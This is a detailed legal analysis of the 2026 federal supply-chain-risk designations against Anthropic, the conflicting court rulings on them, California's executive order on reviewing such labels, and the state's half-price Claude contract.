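Suppose a Pentagon office uses Claude to summarize training manuals. It was told in both posts to stop within six months, and the memorandum of 5 March set the 180-day deadline. The § 3252 designation would apply only if Claude was part of a national security system, which seems unlikely here. The § 4713 designation would apply anyway, because it covers ordinary information technology.

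When Newsom announced California's purchase on 29 June, this office still could not sign a new contract for Claude, because the § 4713 designation remained in force. Agencies may not have applied the rules uniformly. According to the April news reports, the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, was also deploying Mythos.

*A defense contractor on military work.* If a company sold the Army logistics software with Claude built into it, the § 4713 designation barred it from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on that job. That bar was still in force on 29 June. If the software was going into a national security system, the § 3252 designation also applied until Lin blocked it.

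The label's effect is less clear if the company's engineers use Claude to write some of the code but the finished product does not contain Claude. Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" on products that included work done with Anthropic's help. Under § 3252 the contractor would have a reasonable argument that this use was allowed. The DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the general federal purchasing rules, excludes equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". It covers equipment a contractor uses on the job mainly when the contract requires the equipment or significant use of it.

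Section 4713 has no matching exception, and its definition of covered products includes those with "embedded or incidental" information technology. Amodei wrote on 5 March that the designation applied only where customers used Claude "as a direct part of" their Pentagon contracts. People could disagree about what counts as direct, and a cautious contractor would probably have kept Claude out of its Pentagon projects altogether.

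Suppose the same contractor also runs a delivery-tracking service for supermarkets and uses Claude to answer customers' questions. Only the Hegseth directive applied to this work, because both statutes cover only federal purchases.

Government lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. They asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it literally, since he had no authority to impose it. But he had not withdrawn the ban. At the preliminary injunction hearing, the government's lawyer would not agree to an order blocking it and told Lin that the Pentagon "will take action as needed".

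A contractor had good reason to take the ban seriously before Lin blocked it on 26 March, even if its lawyers thought the ban invalid. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, so it could have enforced the ban quietly by giving the next contract to someone else. Several law firms suggested in client alerts that defense contractors reconsider their relationships with Anthropic, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked it about the federal actions. Metz (2026), in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported Anthropic's argument that the principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

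The difference between the designations and the Hegseth directive also explains an apparent contradiction in Anthropic's statements. Amodei, describing only the designation, said publicly on 5 March that it would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. In court, the company estimated that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. That estimate assumed that all the restrictions would stand, leaving Anthropic unable to do any business with federal agencies or defense contractors.

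Suppose California's Department of Motor Vehicles used state money to pay for Claude to draft replies to drivers. None of the four acts would have applied to that purchase in March or June.

Trump's order applied to "EVERY Federal Agency in the United States Government", which does not include state departments. Hegseth's ban applied to those who do business with the military, so it does not cover a state office that issues driving licenses. Under § 3252, four defense officials can exclude suppliers from the Pentagon's own purchases. Section 4713, which the US Congress created in 2018, is headed "Authorities of executive agencies relating to mitigating supply chain risks", and those agencies are federal. The two posts and two statutes do not name states, counties or cities as buyers, or forbid Anthropic from selling to them.

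Section 4713 comes closest to covering a state's computers when it refers to controlled unclassified information on a "non-Federal information system", which a state could own. But the agency head's power applies only to federal purchases, so the provision would matter to a state that handled the information under a federal contract, not to one buying an assistant for its own staff. If the motor vehicle department used a federal grant, the label's effect would depend on the grant's conditions, since the four acts do not mention grants.

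Some parts of state government do work for the military. A public university laboratory with a Pentagon research contract is a defense contractor for that project, and the § 4713 designation would bar Anthropic from being a subcontractor on it. The same university's admissions office could use Claude, although the Hegseth directive, read literally, would have forbidden that too for four weeks in March.

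## How the courts ruled

Anthropic won most of its case in San Francisco and lost its case in Washington. On 27 August, Judge Lin held that the presidential directive, the Hegseth directive and the § 3252 designation were unlawful. On 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the § 4713 designation. The rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean but mostly conflict on the Constitution.

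### The San Francisco case

The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction on 2 April but did not seek an emergency stay, and complied with it for five months. During that time the government filed the documents behind its decision, and both sides asked for summary judgment. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, wholly or mostly, on four of its five claims.

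To win its First Amendment retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that the law protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

Government lawyers argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because such negotiations can raise questions of great public importance, and Anthropic had argued publicly about how the government should use AI. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter speech. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work in AI said those actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

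Lin relied heavily on the two posts to judge the government's motive. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth complained of its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Both accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin took to mean public pressure, since the private negotiations had been polite. She also thought that announcing the punishment on social media before the formal process began made little sense except to make an example of the company.

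The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the usage restrictions for two years and had raised no supply chain concern until the dispute became public. She also cited the government's statement that Anthropic could tamper with Claude whatever the contract said, and concluded that signing would not have prevented the designation. That inference is weak, because on 24 February Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic if it did not sign, which suggests that signing would have been enough.

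Courts apply a more lenient test when the government disciplines its own employees or contractors. Lin held that this test did not apply because a customer has no power to impose a government-wide ban on a company or order other businesses to boycott it. She added that Anthropic would win under the lenient test too. The government had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and by April it was discussing sensitive work involving the company's new Mythos model. Neither action is consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

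The Ninth Circuit had recently rejected a similar retaliation claim by a federal employees' union. Lin found that case different because the hostile remarks there appeared only in talking points accompanying an executive order, whereas Trump and Hegseth put theirs in the orders themselves.

**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to hear from a company before depriving it of a protected interest. A damaged reputation is not enough unless the company also loses a legal right or benefit, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both harms, because the government had officially labeled it an adversary and it had lost its right to compete for federal work. Government lawyers pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

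She drew on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese technology company, as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon must first disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond, unless there is a specific need for urgency.

In an emergency, the government may act before holding a hearing, for example to freeze a terrorist group's money before it disappears. Lin saw no emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude. She also thought a hearing could have changed the outcome, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the assumption in Michael's memorandum that the company could interfere with a deployed model.

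**The § 3252 designation.** Michael had written that Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk because its contract terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin held that § 3252 is about "covert acts or hacks", and Anthropic had stated its position openly. Even with the greatest deference to the Pentagon's expertise, she found nothing to support the government's prediction that a hostile supplier might turn to sabotage. She reasoned that Congress's limits on the power would mean nothing if officials could label any supplier they found stubborn or hard to trust.

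Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He declared less intrusive measures unavailable but discussed none, and his six identical letters to congressional committees left out the explanation the statute requires. Michael, who had written the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence, said reorganizations in 2025 had given his office the job, but he did not say that anyone had changed the regulation. The government called these errors harmless. Lin answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information.

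Finally, Lin found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for agency decisions that lack a reasoned basis. The Pentagon had completed the process within two business days after Hegseth publicly ordered the result. Government lawyers cited a 2022 Supreme Court case that allowed an official to start with a preferred outcome, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. Lin concluded from the haste and the government's changing explanations that the security rationale was a pretext.

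### What Anthropic lost in San Francisco

Anthropic claimed that Trump had violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution authorized him to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that claim. Anthropic had mentioned a few contracting statutes only in passing, and the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The loss made little practical difference because Lin had already found that agencies violated the First Amendment and due process when they carried out the order.

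Anthropic also sued under a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that bars agencies from imposing sanctions or issuing orders without legal authority. It won this claim against the Pentagon and the eight civilian agencies that had ordered an end to the use of Claude. It lost the claim against the five agencies whose steps Lin did not consider final, though she ruled against them on the speech and due process claims.

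Anthropic lost every claim against the Executive Office of the President, the Federal Reserve Board, the Social Security Administration and the National Endowment for the Arts. It had conceded that there was no evidence these four took part.

Lin concluded that she should cancel the § 3252 designation and the Hegseth directive. She concluded that she should also issue a permanent injunction, because cancelling them would not stop agencies from following Trump's order again. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction for a week. The Pentagon remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

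### The Washington case

On 11 March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case was pending. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a military conflict. However, they agreed to hear the case quickly.

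The judges also asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The law firm Jones Walker noted that Lin had treated the same question as decisive in March. At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the label. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg. Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

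Meanwhile, the Pentagon was reconsidering the designation, as the urgent procedure in § 4713 requires. Anthropic responded to the documents it had received on 19 March, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his decision.

Anthropic then challenged the June decision in a second petition (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 18 June 2026). Lawyers call such a petition "protective" because it guards against a later argument that the party challenged the wrong decision or missed a deadline. The D.C. Circuit combined the two cases on 24 June and called for more briefs, which the parties finished filing on 3 August.

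### The majority opinion

Katsas wrote the 25 September opinion, and Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Katsas read § 4713 to mean that a supplier poses a risk if it might "manipulate" how its product works and thereby "deny" a function to the user. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that no bad motive is required, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company can create a supply chain risk by openly training its model to refuse certain tasks.

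That made Anthropic's best factual argument, that it has no back door or remote "kill switch", much less useful. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair reply to Lin's point that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, since refusing updates works only while the old model is good enough.

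The opinion also gives more detail about the military operation that an Anthropic executive had questioned. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, but news reports the company had put into the record said it had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

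Katsas held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of using less intrusive measures. The alternative was to examine every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors, which would have been slow, expensive and uncertain.

Anthropic also argued that the situation was not urgent enough to justify skipping the usual 30 days' notice. Katsas held that any error was harmless because the company had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost. He also rejected the due process claim, holding that the Pentagon's need to move quickly allowed it to hear from Anthropic after it acted.

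The harmless error argument works only if the later hearing was genuine. Hegseth had ended his 27 February post with "This decision is final", which gives some reason to doubt that he reconsidered with an open mind.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning on free speech. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but he saw no causal connection between them. Anthropic had promoted AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's essay in January. Hegseth acted only when the talks broke down.

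Katsas called some of Hegseth's language "pungent" but read the post as a complaint about the contract. Hegseth had demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose and objected to a supplier holding "veto power" over military operations. Katsas thought the Constitution did not require the Pentagon to continue a contractual relationship it considered a security risk.

### The dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, without reaching the First Amendment question. Because Congress listed "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read "manipulate" as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. According to Bot Mutiny, she concluded that Congress did not mean the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

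She also wrote that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

The Clearinghouse summary describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic fell within the statute's definition. It evidently omits a "not", because it attributes the majority's position to her.

The wording of § 4713 partly supports both readings. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate", and also listed extracting data, which a company can do without malice. Those choices favor Katsas's reading. But the full phrase is "otherwise manipulate", which suggests the earlier items are examples of the same kind of conduct. In its ordinary sense, "manipulate" would also cover almost anything a software company does to its own product.

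The majority's broad reading of the definition matters especially for AI because every developer trains its models to do some things and refuse others, so the definition does little to separate a dangerous supplier from a safe one. The main remaining limit is that an exclusion must be necessary for national security, and the majority largely trusted Hegseth's judgment on that. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling and argues that Congress's own words point to a different set of threats.

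### Why both designations could be decided differently

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252. That section requires an adversary who might subvert a national security system, and Lin found no sign of one. Section 4713 requires only a person who might manipulate a product, and Anthropic openly shapes what Claude will do. A judge could consistently accept both conclusions. Congress also gave § 4713 cases to the D.C. Circuit alone, so Lin's judgment did not control the outcome there.

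The judges also worked from different material. Lin considered evidence from outside the Pentagon's file, including Michael's email of 4 March saying that a deal was "very close". Courts in her circuit allow such evidence for constitutional claims and for signs of bad faith. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a designation that Hegseth had since reconsidered and confirmed after receiving Anthropic's objections.

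Both courts deferred to the Pentagon on national security, but to different degrees. Lin asked whether anything in the file supported a fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority let Hegseth choose between the risks of keeping Claude and the drawbacks of removing it. Thayer, who filed a brief in Washington for the Pentagon, criticized Lin's ruling but agreed that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security.

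### The constitutional conflict

The First Amendment rulings are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because Lin was judging much broader actions. A ban across the federal government and a boycott by every military contractor look like punishment, while an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain could just be the result of a failed negotiation.

But Lin also held that the § 3252 designation itself was retaliation. Hegseth signed it the same day as the § 4713 designation, and Michael's memorandum supplied most of the reasons for both. It seems unlikely that Hegseth was punishing speech in one and only enforcing a contract demand in the other.

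The courts disagreed partly because they applied different legal tests. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. The judges also focused on different speech. Katsas considered Anthropic's long-standing advocacy for AI safety, which the Pentagon had tolerated. Lin focused more on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's position in early 2026.

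Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a criticism, so the timing of the posts the next day fits either explanation. Two days before the statement, Hegseth's ultimatum had tied the designation to the contract term, which supports Katsas's explanation. The breadth of the response and Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's. The government probably excluded Anthropic for its refusal and punished it more harshly for its public stance, although neither court put it that way.

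On due process, the facts before the two courts differed somewhat. By September, Anthropic had received the Pentagon's documents on the § 4713 designation, answered them and received a decision, so the D.C. Circuit could point to a hearing that had taken place. But the courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon needed to act quickly on 3 March. Lin found no reason why it could not have heard from Anthropic first, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the action was urgent.

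Neither court has to follow the other. Only the Supreme Court could settle these constitutional questions for both.

### What was in force on 29 June and what is in force now

| Federal action | 29 June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive | Blocked by preliminary injunction | Blocked by permanent injunction |
| Hegseth directive | Blocked by preliminary injunction | Held unlawful and cancelled |
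| § 3252 designation | Blocked by preliminary injunction | Held unlawful and cancelled |
| § 4713 designation | In force, and reaffirmed by Hegseth on 3 June | In force, and upheld by the D.C. Circuit on 25 September |

When Newsom announced California's purchase, no court had made a final ruling on any of the four actions. The D.C. Circuit had combined Anthropic's two challenges to the § 4713 designation the previous Wednesday.

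That designation remains in force while Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition of 13 October, the company argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December. If the full court agrees, it would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the court also suspended it. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

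The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment like Lin's. According to Bot Mutiny, *WIRED* expected in September that both rulings would lead to years of appeals. By early December, no government appeal from the August judgment had been reported. An appeal alone would not revive the § 3252 designation, because the government would also need a court to stay Lin's ruling.

The government's earlier appeal to the Ninth Circuit, No. 26-2011, concerns only the March preliminary injunction. The court had paused that appeal at both sides' request. It is probably moot, since a permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one.

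## California's order on reviewing federal risk labels

On 30 March, four days after Judge Lin issued her preliminary injunction, Newsom signed an order giving California its own procedure for judging federal supply chain risk labels. Lin had delayed the injunction's effect for a week, so both designations of Anthropic were still in force when Newsom signed.

Neither California's *Executive Order N-5-26* nor the governor's press release about it, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), mentions Anthropic. In the release, though, Newsom's office criticized the Trump administration's "recent contracting missteps" and wrote that the order would let the state separate its purchasing approvals from the federal government's "if needed". The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification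 and Procurement Framework* (2026) that many people read this part of the order as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### How the review works

Under section 2, the state's chief information security officer, who works within CDT, must review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer concludes that the designation is "improper", CDT and the Department of General Services (DGS), which oversees much of the state's purchasing, are to issue joint guidance to ensure that state departments and agencies can "continue to easily procure" from the company. The officer may also look into other federal purchasing changes and recommend a response.

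Section 2 is not limited to AI companies, American companies or the two federal laws that Hegseth used. If the Treasury excluded a foreign router maker under § 4713, the officer would have to review that exclusion too.

The order has no instructions for what happens if the officer finds a designation proper. Agencies do not have to stop buying from the company in that case, or while a review is under way. They would not need the guidance to keep buying, but it could reassure them. A purchasing manager who has read that the Pentagon considers a company a threat may want something in writing before renewing its contract.

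The federal actions against Anthropic did not restrict what California could buy with its own money, and section 2 does not add a restriction. Some law firms overstated what section 2 does. Cleary Gottlieb wrote in *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) that agencies may keep buying from a company if the officer finds its label improper, which implies that they otherwise could not. Morgan Lewis wrote in *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) that the state could sometimes go ahead with a purchase "notwithstanding federal restrictions".

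The guidance would also go only to state bodies. Section 2 does not mention cities and counties, though they can buy Claude at the same discount.

### What "improper" could mean

The order does not define "improper". The officer could take it to mean unlawful, unsupported by evidence, or politically motivated.

The choice of question would matter in Anthropic's case. Since September, an officer asking only about legality would have found that courts had struck down one designation and upheld the other. An officer asking whether Claude is insecure could point to the government's concession that it is no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The two federal courts disagreed about motive.

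A chief information security officer is better placed to judge technical evidence than law or motive. Vitaliy Panych, who held the job when Newsom signed the order, had worked in cybersecurity for the state's prison, employment and tax agencies, according to StateScoop's *California's cybersecurity chief to step down after 7 years*. Some of the federal evidence could be classified, and the order does not explain how the officer would get access to it.

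A more basic problem with the test is that a label can be justified for the Pentagon but irrelevant to California. The D.C. Circuit majority worried about a model that might refuse a military task, which matters little to an office that answers questions about driving licenses. Under section 2, the officer judges the federal designation rather than the risk to the state's own systems. If the designation was sound but had no bearing on California's work, the state would not have to issue any guidance. A test based on the state's own risk would have been more useful, and it would not have required a state official to judge the Pentagon's decision.

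Section 2 also has no deadline, unlike the order's other sections, as the law firm DLA Piper pointed out in *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI procurement standards* (2026). It creates a continuing duty, which makes sense because nobody can schedule federal designations, but Newsom could have given the officer a fixed number of days after each one. The officer does not have to publish a finding, give reasons or hear from the company. Because the order expressly creates no enforceable rights, a labeled company could not use it to sue for a review.

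### Whether "new" includes Anthropic

Hegseth designated Anthropic on 3 March, 27 days before Newsom signed the order. The word "new" most naturally covers only designations made after the order took effect. Piedmont Exedra's *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026) likewise reported that California would make its own decision "the next time" the federal government labeled a business. On that reading, section 2 did not cover Anthropic, the only American company known to have received the label.

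"New" could also mean "recent". The dispute with Anthropic was the obvious reason for writing section 2, and the law firm Alston & Bird thought the order appeared intended to insulate the state's purchasing decisions. But Newsom could have made sure the section included Anthropic by leaving out "new".

The officer could instead have examined Anthropic's label, or Trump's instruction to civilian agencies, under the optional power to review "other federal procurement changes". But that power leads only to recommendations, so DGS and CDT would not have had to issue guidance.

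Hegseth's decision of 3 June to keep the § 4713 designation probably did not count as new under section 2 of Newsom's order. Section 2 refers to new designations, not new decisions about old ones, and Anthropic had the same label before and after. But Hegseth made the decision after the order, and Anthropic challenged it in a separate petition, so an officer who wanted to review it could have made a reasonable case, and the order would not have prevented the review. A Pentagon designation replacing the § 3252 one that Lin cancelled, or a label from another federal agency, would clearly be new.

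### The rest of the order

Most of the order concerns how California buys and uses AI. Section 1 gave DGS and CDT 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies seeking state business. Companies would explain their safeguards against harmful bias in their models, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and violations of civil rights and liberties, including unlawful surveillance. The law firm Wiley noted in *California’s AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* that this part is not limited to AI vendors.

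The order refers to certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting, "allowing" companies to explain their policies. Many summaries used firmer language. DLA Piper wrote that companies "would be required" to make these statements, and *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, also described a requirement. Newsom would still have to decide whether to adopt whatever the departments recommended. If he did, a company that misdescribed its safeguards could face claims under existing fraud laws, as Ropes & Gray pointed out.

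Section 3 gave the state's Government Operations Agency the same 120 days to recommend changes to the rules on excluding contractors. The changes were meant to keep state bodies from contracting with anyone a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. California would need a court ruling to exclude a company on these grounds, but one official could decide that a federal label was improper. The difference is reasonable because exclusion takes business away from a company, while the guidance only preserves an existing option.

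Section 4 covers adoption. Within 120 days, state agencies were to help employees get access to "vetted GenAI tools" (generative AI, which produces text, images and other content) with privacy and cybersecurity safeguards. They were also to expand AI training, publish a toolkit for collecting less personal data, and pilot a website or app that organizes public services around events such as losing a home in a disaster or looking for a job. Section 5 called for guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video.

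### Doubts and defenses

The law firms' main doubt about section 2 concerned preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Akin Gump said the review arguably raised this problem and noted that the order does not explain how California would respond to a challenge. Cleary Gottlieb wrote that a labeled company could "theoretically" keep seeking California contracts, subject to legal challenges. Ropes & Gray called the order "legally modest" overall but warned that section 2 could become a flashpoint in later disputes with the Trump administration.

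Whether a state may lawfully disregard a federal label depends on more than this order. But section 2 by itself would be hard to challenge, because guidance that agencies may buy a product does not conflict with federal law if no federal rule forbids the purchase. A challenge would be more likely to succeed if the guidance covered a purchase subject to federal conditions.

Akin Gump found no guidance in the order for companies that sell to both California and the federal government, whose requirements may conflict. Cleary Gottlieb gave the example of bias. California may want a vendor to certify that it has safeguards against harmful bias, while Trump's December 2025 executive order treats some state rules against algorithmic discrimination as a way of forcing ideology into AI models. A company could struggle to write one policy that satisfies both governments.

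The law firm Ropes & Gray offered the best legal defense of Newsom's order. On 20 March, the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws, but its proposal would have left states in charge of "state government procurement and use of AI". Newsom's order falls within that exception. The proposal is not law, but it would now be awkward for the administration to argue that states should not choose their own AI suppliers.

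Others defended the order on policy grounds. In *California's AI Executive Order Is a Good Start*, Kim found "a lot to like" in its move from designing policy to carrying it out. The Government Contractor (2026), a trade newsletter, carried a prediction that California's terms would affect companies' AI policies nationally or even globally.

Cat Casey, a partner at the advisory firm Masters AI Legal, was more enthusiastic in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026). Casey called section 2 the order's most consequential clause, because the Pentagon had used procurement to exclude a vendor and California could use it to bring that vendor back. Casey also argued that purchasing rules are faster to make than legislation. But the article overstates the speed by saying the new standards would control access to California's market from 28 July,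 which was only the deadline for recommendations.

### Did the Claude purchase come from the order?

The Next Web, in *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026), called the Anthropic agreement the first major commercial deal to emerge from the order's framework of vendor standards. The dates make this doubtful. Newsom announced the purchase on 29 June, but the certification recommendations were not due until 28 July, 120 days after he signed the order. DGS and CDT could have finished early or tested a draft on Anthropic, but the state's public accounts of the purchase mention neither.

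Those accounts mostly credit other orders. In June, the Office of the Governor of California said the partnership built on Newsom's orders on generative AI and government efficiency. Near the end of the announcement, the office wrote that "it supplements" the March order, but "it" may not mean the purchase, because the preceding paragraphs are about a May order on job losses and various consumer protections. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), published on 8 July, does not mention the March order. In August, the Governor of California's *California’s latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026) listed the purchase among the results of a 2025 order on government efficiency.

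Section 4 is a more plausible link, because the purchase made a generative AI tool available to state employees and Newsom announced it within the 120 days. But none of the three accounts explicitly makes that connection. Even if section 4 did prompt the deal, California would have been acting on its plan to use more AI, not applying new standards to vendors.

Section 2 seems to have played no part in the purchase. According to The Next Web, Chris Given, who heads CDT, told Politico that the federal designation "just didn't come up" during the contract negotiations. CDT is one of the two departments that would have had to issue guidance if the security officer had found the label improper, so Given would presumably have known of such a finding. An internal review could still have taken place without affecting the talks.

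### Results by December 2026

As of early December, California does not appear to have published a review of Anthropic's designation, any guidance under section 2 or the certification recommendations due on 28 July. It may have done this work without publishing it. The recommendations were to go to Newsom, who does not have to release them, and the officer can keep a review internal.

Newsom's later order gives little sign of progress. He signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, seven weeks after the deadline. It lists guidelines, reports and pilot projects that followed his 2023 order on AI. It describes the aims of the March order but names no results from it.

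Panych, the official responsible for section 2, announced in 2026 that he was leaving for a technology company, and StateScoop described his post as open. Section 2 does not provide for anyone else to do the reviews, so a vacancy could delay them.

California released AI recommendations on 18 November that came from the September order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a state power to order the shutdown of dangerous models. The recommendations concern the safety duties of AI developers, not state purchasing or federal risk labels.

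## What California and Anthropic agreed

In June, California negotiated a statewide contract for Claude. The state did not order a set number of subscriptions, and each agency decides whether to buy anything under the contract.

The half-price discount applies to each seat, or one employee's subscription. Anthropic also agreed to train state workers for free, and its developers will give agencies technical help and advice on fitting Claude into their work. Cities and counties get the same terms, including training and technical help, according to the California Department of Technology.

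State offices could already buy Claude. The California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) described how agencies could get Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. They could use the state's contracts with cloud companies such as Amazon, buy from an online marketplace of pre-approved products, or deal directly with a vendor or reseller. The June agreement offered a lower price and less paperwork. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic’s AI tools at half price* notes that Maryland had made a similar deal for Claude in 2025.

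Under this agreement, state employees get Claude only if their agency has bought them seats, although the Governor of California described it in August as "available to all state employees".

### How an agency orders Claude

The SITeS contracts took effect on 29 June, the day of Newsom's announcement, according to the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026). They are meant for low-risk office work, such as drafting, summarizing, scheduling and translation.

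The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* sets out the steps. State and local bodies "may" use the contracts, so an agency can buy a different product or nothing.

Suppose a licensing board under the governor's authority wants 50 seats to help its staff draft letters. The price and terms are already settled, but the board should first read the contract and the user instructions, which CDT posts on Cal eProcure, the state's purchasing website. It must then fill in a risk assessment for the planned use. If it rates the use as low risk, it keeps the assessment for any later audit and sends CDT only an order on Form 20A.

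If the board also wanted Claude to recommend which applicants should get a license, it would probably have to rate that use as moderate or high risk. It would then have to send the assessment to CDT and wait for recommendations before buying. For a high-risk use, it would also have to consult CDT.

This saves time on routine purchases, but it depends on agencies rating themselves accurately. CDT does not receive the low-risk assessments, so it might not learn of a mistaken one until an audit.

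CDT only encourages local governments and state bodies outside the governor's direct authority to assess the risks. A county could therefore order Claude for sensitive work without the review that a state department would need, unless the county's own rules required one.

### Where the state already used Claude

The Office of the Governor of California listed five uses that were already under way:

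- The Department of Motor Vehicles used Claude to improve customer service and shorten waits.
- The Department of Health Care Services, which runs California's Medicaid program (public health insurance for people with low incomes), used it in internal work. It is the largest Medicaid agency in the country.
- CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services used two specialized products, Claude Security and Claude Code, to find flaws in the state's software, decide which were most urgent and fix them.
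- Claude helped run Engaged California, an online platform where residents discuss public policy. The platform began with people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires, who left 2,500 comments over six months, and later took up AI policy.
- State workers used Claude in developing Poppy, an assistant with ready-made queries for common government tasks.

Newsom's office did not explain whether Claude answers drivers' questions itself or helps the employees who do. It also did not say whether Poppy runs on Claude or whether Claude only helped to build it. Poppy is a separate service that the state began testing in September 2025, and the California Department of Technology included it in the rates it charges departments from 1 July 2026. A department could therefore use Poppy for simple tasks and buy Claude seats only for staff who need more.

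Fixing the state's software also seems a poor fit for a contract aimed at low-risk office work, because a bad repair could shut down a public service or open a new security hole. But CDT and the emergency services office were fixing software this way before the contract took effect, so they may have bought Claude another way. In June, Anthropic launched a $15 million program that gives state and local governments Claude credits and other help with cyber defense. StateScoop reported that California and Texas were the first states to join.

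According to StateScoop, the state will evaluate deployments case by case under its AI policies, and agencies remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy. These safeguards matter most in programs like Medicaid, where a wrong summary of someone's file could affect their care.

### What the discount leaves open

Neither Newsom's announcement nor CDT's July account gives the price per seat, so taxpayers can't work out what an agency will pay from the 50% discount alone. The contract on Cal eProcure has more detailed terms.

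The announcements also do not state whether a seat includes unlimited use. Vendors often charge separately for the amount of text a model processes, which can be large when the model writes software or works through long files. A per-seat discount would not limit those charges.

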